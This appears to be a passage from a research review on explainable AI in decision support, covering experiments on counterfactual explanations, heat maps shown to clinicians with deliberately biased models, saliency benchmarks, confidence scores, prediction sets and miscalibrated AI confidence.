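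The evidence that feedback helps is still weak. The interval for feedback with explanations includes zero and rests on 24 results. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. To check this, Berger and colleagues added the factors from the 2024 analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They acknowledge that only experiments that vary feedback can show that it causes the improvement. A short period of feedback may not be enough, since Cau and Spano's participants received it during practice and still gained no clear benefit from SHAP scores.

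Even if the theory is right, a bank would struggle to apply it. The outcome of a loan may take years to appear, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Loan officers could train on old cases with known outcomes, but those would include only people the bank had approved.

### Causal conclusions drawn from explanations

People also use explanations to decide what to do, such as how to improve their chances of getting a loan. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause.

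In the first experiment, 93 people advised an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, while others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, or seem irrelevant, such as keeping an office plant. One group was told nothing about AI. A second was told that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third was also given an explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had kept an office plant.

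Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to have higher salaries and how strongly they would advise Tom to acquire that factor to try to raise his pay. The first rating measures beliefs about association, and the second measures beliefs about causation. Participants who had seen explanations gave significantly stronger advice than either of the other groups, but their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of participants who had seen only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not just what they thought would predict one.

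The effect was small, and the explanations made no significant difference to advice about a degree or the choice between public and private sector, where ratings were already high. Tešić and Hahn also wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a real model, and every explanation implied that the factor would help. The group that saw only the prediction had no information about the direction or importance of each factor, so part of the effect might come from that information and not from the counterfactual wording. The two groups' similar expectations count against this, however.

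In the second experiment, 271 people did the same task, and half of them also read a warning. For those who saw explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, and that neither these correlations nor the explanations show what causes a higher salary. Among people who had no warning, the result was the same as in the first experiment. With the warning, advice to act was significantly weaker and no longer differed significantly from the advice of people who had seen only the prediction. The warning reduced the error, but groups of about 45 people are too small to show that it eliminated it. Participants also saw the warning again before every set of questions, so a single line at the bottom of a bank's letter might have less effect.

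Neither experiment tested feature attributions. A counterfactual describes a change and its result, as people often do when they talk about causes, so it may invite causal conclusions more strongly than a bar chart does. But an applicant who reads "late payments +9" can easily take it as advice, and nothing in the chart indicates that paying on time from now on might not lower her risk by nine points. Researchers could test whether attributions also invite causal conclusions by repeating the second experiment with SHAP charts in place of the sentences about Tom.

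## Studies with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments described so far were novices. Doctors know what a diseased lung looks like, so they should more easily notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. A team at the university tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model, and found that most of the harm from the model remained.

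### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reported an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each completed an online survey of nine vignettes, or case descriptions, about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

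According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. Three of the six AI cases used biased models, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

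One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers made it by training a network to predict age from X-rays and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, rather than the lungs. Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its maps highlighted body fat.

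Without AI, participants judged 73% of the diagnoses correctly. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points. Each group made about 2,000 judgments with the biased models. If those judgments were all independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.8 to +5.2 for the 2.2-point gain, and from −1.1 to +4.1 for the 1.5-point gain with the standard model. Both results are therefore compatible with a small benefit or none, but the heat maps are unlikely to have undone even half of that loss from biased predictions.

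### Why the heat maps did not undo the harm

Jabbour's maps showed what the model relied on, whereas saliency maps in the earlier tests with planted cues often failed to show whether a model relied on a hospital tag. She told The Hospitalist that her team considered the faults obvious and had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the predictions. Maps in ordinary use are usually less clear, so the experiment tested explanations under favourable conditions.

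The map shows bones in yellow and green, but it doesn't show that the model is responding to age. To benefit from the map, a doctor has to notice that the highlighted area is outside the lungs, work out that a model diagnosing pneumonia should not depend on that area, and then judge the patient as if she had never seen the prediction. She can fail at any of these steps. Even a doctor who recognised that the model was responding to age might have thought this reasonable, because pneumonia is more common in old age.

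A doctor who completed every step would learn only that the prediction was worthless. The heat map contains no evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia, so at best it could return participants to their unaided accuracy of 73%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, the share of people without a disease whom the clinician correctly clears. Participants were diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

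One alternative is to help the doctor check the AI's answer directly. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compares verification-based support with explanations and with AI advice alone. It cites Jacobs and colleagues, who found that convincing explanations can lead users to trust wrong decisions.

Jabbour's participants were younger than the average clinician, and their jobs involved deciding on treatment. Other specialists, such as radiologists, might understand the maps better.

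### Saliency maps and radiologists' markings

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that a heat map could show a doctor whether a model relies on the areas she would examine. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software also use heat maps to show where the disease is. Researchers can test how well the maps locate disease by comparing them with radiologists' markings.

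The most detailed comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022). The researchers trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, using labels that said which findings were present but not where they were. Two radiologists outlined each finding on a separate set of images, and three others independently outlined the same findings. The researchers compared the two sets of outlines to measure how closely experts agree, and used that agreement as a benchmark for seven saliency methods.

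They used two measures:

- **Overlap:** the area that lies inside both outlines, divided by the area that lies inside at least one of them.
- **Hit rate:** how often the single most important point falls inside the first two radiologists' outline.

The measures can give opposite results. One map of fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078, but its brightest point was in the right place.

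GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods. When the network had correctly detected the finding, GradCAM's overlap was on average 27% lower than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. GradCAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). Its maps were worst for small findings and complicated shapes. The network was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes and wires, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

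Such a mismatch can have several causes, because the researchers test a model and a saliency method together. The table follows Saporta and colleagues' reasoning and adds the possibility of an accidental match.

| | The map describes the model correctly | The map misdescribes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the diseased area** | Match | Mismatch, and a doctor may reject a sound model |
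| **The model uses something else** | Mismatch, which exposes the fault | Mismatch, or an accidental match that hides the fault |

Models sometimes rely on irrelevant parts of an image. *Mask of Truth* describes medical models that learn spurious cues and then perform poorly on data from elsewhere. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube a doctor inserted to treat it. A map that highlighted the tube would not match the radiologist's outline, but it would correctly show what the network relied on.

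The method can also be at fault. GradCAM's map has only 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches over an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. Each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide, so the map can't trace the edge of a small lesion even if the network responded to the right spot. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the poor results.

A radiologist outlines the whole of a wire, but the network learned only to detect whether a wire is present, and a short piece may be enough for that. A low overlap between the outline and the map would then not mean that the model or the map is at fault. The hit rate partly avoids this problem because it requires only one point of the map to fall inside the outline.

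The comparison can show that a map is a poor guide to where the disease is, which matters to anyone who buys software for that purpose, but not that the model relies on the wrong parts of the image. A developer could test that by covering the outlined area and checking whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag on the horse photographs. Saporta and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, and their results support this whichever component is responsible.

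### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin disease. Each saw 12 images and typed up to three possible diagnoses per image. All received an AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a GradCAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

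The task was so hard that, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (about 26 points) and smallest with the written explanations (about 18). When *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, Zewe reported for MIT in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the prediction. However, the 95% interval for the difference between prediction alone and written explanations runs from 21 points in favour of the prediction to 4 points in favour of the explanations. With only about 38 physicians in each group, the study can't establish which kind of help was best. There was no sign that heat maps improved on the prediction alone, although they slightly increased the physicians' confidence.

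Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. But accuracy that starts near 11.5% can't fall far. Low accuracy also undermines the study's measure of deference, which classed participants as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of the 12 cases, so a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being classed as deferential. Better evidence for the protective effect of expertise is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

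The same study included 623 members of the public, who had to tell harmless moles from melanoma and started from a much higher accuracy of 70%. Heat maps made little difference. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and 9.5 points with a heat map, while a wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and 15.3 points with a heat map. Written explanations had stronger effects, adding 13.4 points when the AI was right and taking away 21.1 when it was wrong.

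The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice might explain part of it because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

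Other studies are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports that explainable AI made melanoma diagnosis more accurate. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, compared with conventional AI. Its explanations combined highlighted regions with written reasons, so we can't tell whether a saliency map alone would have had the same effect.

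Explanations also take time to read, which matters in a busy clinic. If a doctor reads 60 images a day and spends ten seconds on each explanation, she loses ten minutes a day, which is hard to justify for a gain as small as the neurosurgeons'. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows*, published online in *Human Factors* in April 2026, examined how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, diagnostic accuracy and perceptions, and the way AI fits into their work.

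### Vignettes and live care

The clinicians in Jabbour's study, the physicians in Xu's study and the neurosurgeons all judged images or case descriptions, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. With vignettes, researchers know the correct diagnosis, can give everyone the same cases, and can use a deliberately biased model, which would be unethical with real patients.

Vignette studies give good evidence about how clinicians read an explanation, but weaker evidence about how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in Xu's study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might reveal the AI's mistake. The doctor may also be tired, short of time and responsible for what happens to the patient.

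Studies in live care are rare. The systematic review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. At most five of those eight were prospective deployments, since at least three were surveys or experiments outside routine care. Even a deployment may not compare doctors who see an explanation with doctors who see only the prediction. Research on tools intended for patient care may also use prototypes. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals compared explanations in a prototype system that warns of worsening heart failure.

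### Validation or explanation

Critics conclude from results like Jabbour's that developers and hospitals should establish a model's accuracy before deployment and not expect doctors to detect faults from heat maps, since an explanation doesn't show that a prediction is true. Clinical validation can establish accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses in the kind of patients doctors will use it for.

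Overall accuracy isn't enough to detect a biased model. Suppose a hospital tests a biased pneumonia model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are 80 or over, and 30% of each age group have pneumonia. The model is right for 90% of the younger patients but diagnoses pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. It is right for 720 younger patients and 60 older ones, an overall accuracy of 78%, which might look acceptable. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups, 90% and 30%, reveal the fault, and nobody has to interpret a picture. *An Exploratory Study*, which cites Jabbour's results, calls for validation in the intended population, tests on subgroups chosen in advance, and monitoring after deployment.

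Validation also has a weakness, because somebody has to think of the right subgroup to test. A model that relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital tag, will pass if the cue also appears in the test data. Heat maps can help developers find such cues, as they did in Lapuschkin's study. This use is compatible with Jabbour's recommendation that researchers identify biased behaviour before deployment. At that stage they have time to investigate a suspicious map, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient.

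Hatherley and colleagues also defend giving explanations to doctors. They hold that an imperfect explanation can still improve understanding, and cite Wang and Yin (2021), who found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output. Some explanation methods may not help with these predictions, however. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP often did no better than guessing on this kind of question.

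They also argue that explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. The maps helped the radiologists rely on the AI more appropriately, which Jabbour's participants failed to do. Haag's small average effect across many fields doesn't rule out such a benefit.

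The difference between the two studies may come from whether the map helps a doctor check the answer. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung and see whether it contains a lesion, but she finds nothing in highlighted bone to confirm or refute pneumonia, so she has to reason about the model instead. Vasconcelos's finding that people rely less blindly on AI when checking is easy fits this interpretation, but nobody has tested it by giving the same doctors both kinds of map.

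Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation can't show that an output is true, but reply that it can help justify a doctor's decision, particularly alongside what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations. These describe how the company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the people who would use it. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points. This combination is reasonable, but most of the justification comes from the information about reliability, which validation provides. A doctor who had that information and no heat map would have a much better justification than one who had only the heat map.

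They respond to the charge that explanations encourage overreliance by arguing that human explanations do too, and are often biased, yet doctors rely on them in serious cases. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban explanations because they sometimes mislead. But it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to add heat maps to an existing system, because the hospital needs to compare predictions with heat maps to the same predictions shown alone, not to a human colleague's explanations.

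They suggest reducing the risk by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before the AI's advice appears. Xu and colleagues also recommend that the clinician go first, but in their experiment the order of judgment and advice made no detectable difference to physicians' final accuracy (2 points, with an interval of about 7 points on either side). Their evidence that seeing the AI first makes people more deferential relies partly on the measure that also counts physicians who ignore the AI.

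Hatherley and colleagues call for careful training of doctors and detailed monitoring of medical AI after it reaches the market. They do not offer explanations as a substitute for validation, and they reject the idea that any single remedy will solve the problem of black boxes. They therefore disagree with the critics mainly about whether an explanation adds anything once a model has passed validation. A hospital could test this by giving heat maps to a random half of the doctors who use such a model. If the true benefit were the 1.5 points seen with Jabbour's standard model, the hospital would need about 12,500 independent diagnoses in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

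## Experiments on showing uncertainty to users

The heat maps in these medical studies did little to help clinicians recognize which predictions to doubt. A more direct approach is to show the model's confidence beside each prediction, for example "90% sure". In experiments, people who see these scores tend to follow the AI more often when the score is high, but their final decisions are often no more accurate.

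### Confidence scores compared with a Shapley chart

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both confidence scores and attributions on the same task. They recruited 72 people online. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's.

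Half of the participants saw how confident the AI was, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were calibrated. Some participants had to choose without seeing the AI's answer, but this made no significant difference. The 40 cases were drawn equally from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so they included more hard cases than usual. The AI got 75% of them right, and participants working alone got 65% right.

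Participants who were not shown the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the scores switched significantly more often when the AI was more than 80% confident. The scores therefore helped people judge when to trust the AI, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final decisions.

Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and the AI was more accurate than participants at every confidence level. Participants who rejected the AI's least confident answers usually replaced them with slightly worse ones. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few decisions.

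In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values with each prediction. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one shown confidence scores and one shown only the AI's predictions. People with the chart switched about as often as those with only the prediction, and they did not switch more often when the AI was confident. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the other groups'. But with nine people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The switching results are better evidence that people did not use the chart to judge the AI's confidence.

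The chart did contain that information, because completeness meant that a reader could add up the bars. If the positive and negative bars nearly cancelled out, the model was unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, which seems equally sensible whether the model is 55% or 95% sure.

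### When confidence scores can improve decisions

Suppose an AI assesses loan applications and is confident about half of them. It is right in 95% of the confident half and 65% of the unsure half. A loan officer is right in 70% of each half. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of 80%. If the officer follows it only when it is confident and otherwise uses her own judgment, the accuracy is (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5%.

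The gain equals the share of unsure cases times the officer's advantage over the AI on those cases, or 0.5 × (70 − 65) = 2.5 points. The table shows the results when the officer uses the same strategy under less favourable conditions. The first figure in each pair is for the confident half.

| Situation | AI's accuracy | Officer's accuracy | Always follow the AI | Switch when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
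| Scores separate good cases from bad | 95%, 65% | 70%, 70% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Scores carry no information | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Officer struggles with the same cases as the AI | 95%, 65% | 80%, 60% | 80% | 77.5% |

If the scores don't separate good cases from bad, an officer who acts on them does worse than one who always follows the AI. The last row resembles the census experiment, where participants had no advantage on the cases that were hard for the AI. Confidence scores can therefore work as intended without improving decisions.

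Even the favourable case, a gain of 2.5 points, is hard to detect. If each participant judges 40 applications, an experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Probabilities in visual and verbal tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with other kinds of support in two very different tasks. In the visual task, university students chose the panel that completed a pattern. The researchers divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. For students who had an AI, it was right on six of the ten.

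Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every option did best, but the differences between the four groups were not significant. Of the other three, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw a written explanation from a language model, and one saw a heat map made by covering parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changed. When the AI was wrong, students with probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those with written explanations. With 20 students per group, the differences in this measure also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

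Even the students who saw probabilities were only about as accurate as the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had used the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule automates the loan officer's strategy from the worked example, and the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that students did not fully use. However, the figure was calculated afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

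The verbal task used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI's right answers followed | AI's wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
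| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing students the AI's probabilities did not help, and students who saw them did worse than the AI alone. The AI, ChatGPT-5, often gave a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong, so the probabilities did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The language model's explanations helped much more, and were the only support that raised students' accuracy above the AI's 60%. Unlike attributions, they argued for an answer, so a student could follow the argument and look for a mistake. The result may also depend on the questions chosen, because the AI made only four mistakes, and these may have been unusually easy or hard to spot.

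Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, report that confidence scores helped in a third setting, planning meals for people with diabetes. They divided 108 participants into six groups, each with a different kind of support. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence became more accurate, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that confidence scores work better than explanations, because the groups were small and the tests measured improvement within each group rather than differences between groups. The paper's abstract and results are also inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy.

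### Percentages, ranges and verbal hedges

Showing confidence as a percentage has the most evidence, but the results vary. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Tschandl and colleagues found that AI support with confidence scores made medical diagnoses more accurate than AI support without them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had more effect on whether they accepted it.

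A range can give information that a single percentage omits. If an applicant's estimated risk ranges from 15% to 60%, for example, the officer has a reason to ask for more documents before refusing her. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that people make better decisions with an interval and a point estimate than with the estimate alone. The benefit depends on whether the officer understands the range.

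Verbal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", seem less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. A hedge helps only if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. If a language model hedges almost everything it writes, the hedges don't help users decide which answers to check.

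Language models can also express uncertainty in other ways, such as by highlighting the parts of a response that are most likely to be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) review several studies of expressed uncertainty and conclude that only some forms improve appropriate reliance. Many language models are overconfident, so a phrase or percentage expressing confidence may mislead readers even if they understand it perfectly.

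### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists several possible answers instead of one. The most common way to build it is conformal prediction, which works as follows for a model that diagnoses skin conditions:

1. Run the model on cases with known diagnoses that it did not see in training, and record the probability it gave to each correct diagnosis.
2. Find the cut-off that the correct diagnosis reached in 90% of these cases, for example a probability of 15%.
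3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

If the model gives eczema 70%, psoriasis 20% and everything else less than 15%, the set is eczema and psoriasis. With a small correction for the number of known cases, sets built this way include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones. The sets tend to be longer when the model is unsure.

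Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets in a randomised experiment with 450 people. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. One group had no help, another saw the AI's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers built the conformal sets to contain the correct answer about as often as the lists of three did.

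People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with the lists of three in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the task on emotions, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. But the AI's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. The AI alone did better than people with conformal sets in two of the three tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sets' smaller size and to the information their size gives about uncertainty, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The benefit was greatest when the set had only one member, which is the AI's first choice without two distracting alternatives. No group saw that first choice with a percentage, so the study doesn't show that sets are better than ordinary confidence scores.

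Unlike percentages, a set also doesn't show which of its members is more likely, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A doctor would see the same set whether the model gave eczema 70% and psoriasis 20%, or 46% and 44%. For a loan with only two possible outcomes, a set containing both would show the officer that the model is uncertain, but not which outcome it gave the higher probability.

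People can also easily misunderstand the stated rate, which is an average over many cases, not the chance that a particular set is right. If sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in a group of 800 but only 70% in another group of 200, the overall rate is still 90%. A doctor who trusted that figure for a patient in the smaller group would be overconfident.

Prediction sets are more useful for narrowing down a long list. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. They also cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label. This restriction prevents people from wrongly overruling the AI, but it also prevents them from choosing the correct label when the set omits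 it.

### Confidence scores that are wrong

Confidence scores are not always calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities each photograph showed. Each participant answered, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence differed between three groups.

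| AI's average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Improvement over people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Raising or lowering the AI's stated confidence by ten points removed roughly 40% of the benefit of its advice. People followed too many of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions and rejected too many of the underconfident AI's correct ones. Only about a quarter of the people in these two groups noticed that the stated confidence was wrong.

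In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. But they also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and their results did not significantly improve. They might have done better by adjusting the AI's stated confidence, for example by treating 80% as 70%, but they seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable in general.

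In contrast, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Both findings can be right. If people ignore an AI that is usually better than they are, exaggerated confidence may lead them to follow it more often, but it will make decisions worse when people already follow the AI too much. A bank that exaggerated its model's confidence would also make it harder for its officers to catch the model's mistakes.

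People can learn to correct for miscalibration if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. They found out after every answer whether they had been right.

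Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned to use the confidence scores well, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the formula

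log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The number b measures general trust, and w measures how strongly the person responds to the stated confidence. Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each answer, they adjusted both numbers according to how wrong they had been. In the group with reversed confidence, those who learned the pattern ended with a negative w, while the others ended with a w near zero, so they had learned only to ignore the scores.

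The task made learning unusually easy. Even in the group with the supposedly standard AI, when the AI stated 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, according to the distributions the researchers used. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A loan officer whose AI is right in 95% of confident cases and 65% of unsure ones would need far more examples to learn the difference, and loan outcomes arrive slowly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best way to combine the AI's judgment with a person's is quicker to learn when the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's own, but this mathematical result does not show that real officers would learn it in time.

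### Uncertainty about the explanation itself

All these experiments displayed uncertainty about a prediction or an answer, and none displayed error bars on an attribution, so they don't establish whether such error bars would help. Participants in the user study of BayesLIME weren't asked to interpret an interval either.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. There was no detectable difference between the three groups in how confident they were in their decisions or how much they reported relying on the AI. Participants were, however, more confident when the AI's certainty was high. The experiment did not test showing people uncertainty about the explanation itself, so even a clear benefit would not have established whether they should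 see it.

Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. People can apparently use a visible sign that an explanation is unreliable. However, the contradictions occurred naturally, so those three responses may have differed from the others in other ways. A contradiction is also easier to understand than an error bar.

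Future experiments would need to measure more than the accuracy of participants' decisions. Suppose the model's estimate of 34% barely changes when the bank retrains it, but the score for existing debt ranges from +2 to +20 points. The officer has no new reason to doubt the prediction, but she should not tell the applicant that debt was the main reason. A study that counted only correct loan decisions would miss the benefit of showing her this range. Researchers could ask participants which reasons they would give the applicant, and count how often those reasons disappear after retraining. They should also check for the reaction that Li and colleagues observed, in case wide error bars make people distrust stable predictions.

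### Reasons a person can check

People can use a confidence score to judge how much to doubt a prediction, but the score doesn't include a reason that they can check or contest. If a bank tells an applicant only that its model predicts with 90% confidence that she will default, she cannot show that the figure is wrong. If the bank also lists her late payments as a reason, she can dispute them.

In the worked example, a good reason might raise the officer's accuracy by up to 11.5 percentage points. If the officer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, at least one of them is right in 98.5% of the confident cases and 89.5% of the unsure ones, or 94% overall. An officer who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore reach 94%, while the strategy based on confidence reaches 82.5%. To get closer to 94%, the officer needs information about the individual case.

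A loan officer may know something the model doesn't, such as that the applicant has just started a better-paid job. Hullman and colleagues show that a calibrated probability can lead to a worse decision than the officer's own information would, because the model is calibrated only for the facts it has. The officer can't tell from a percentage whether the model has already counted the new job, but she might be able to tell from an attribution that lists income and the figure the model used.

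Some evidence suggests that reasons help when people can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations pointing to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The logic questions in the study by Cohen and colleagues also fit this pattern, because students could test each step of the argument themselves.

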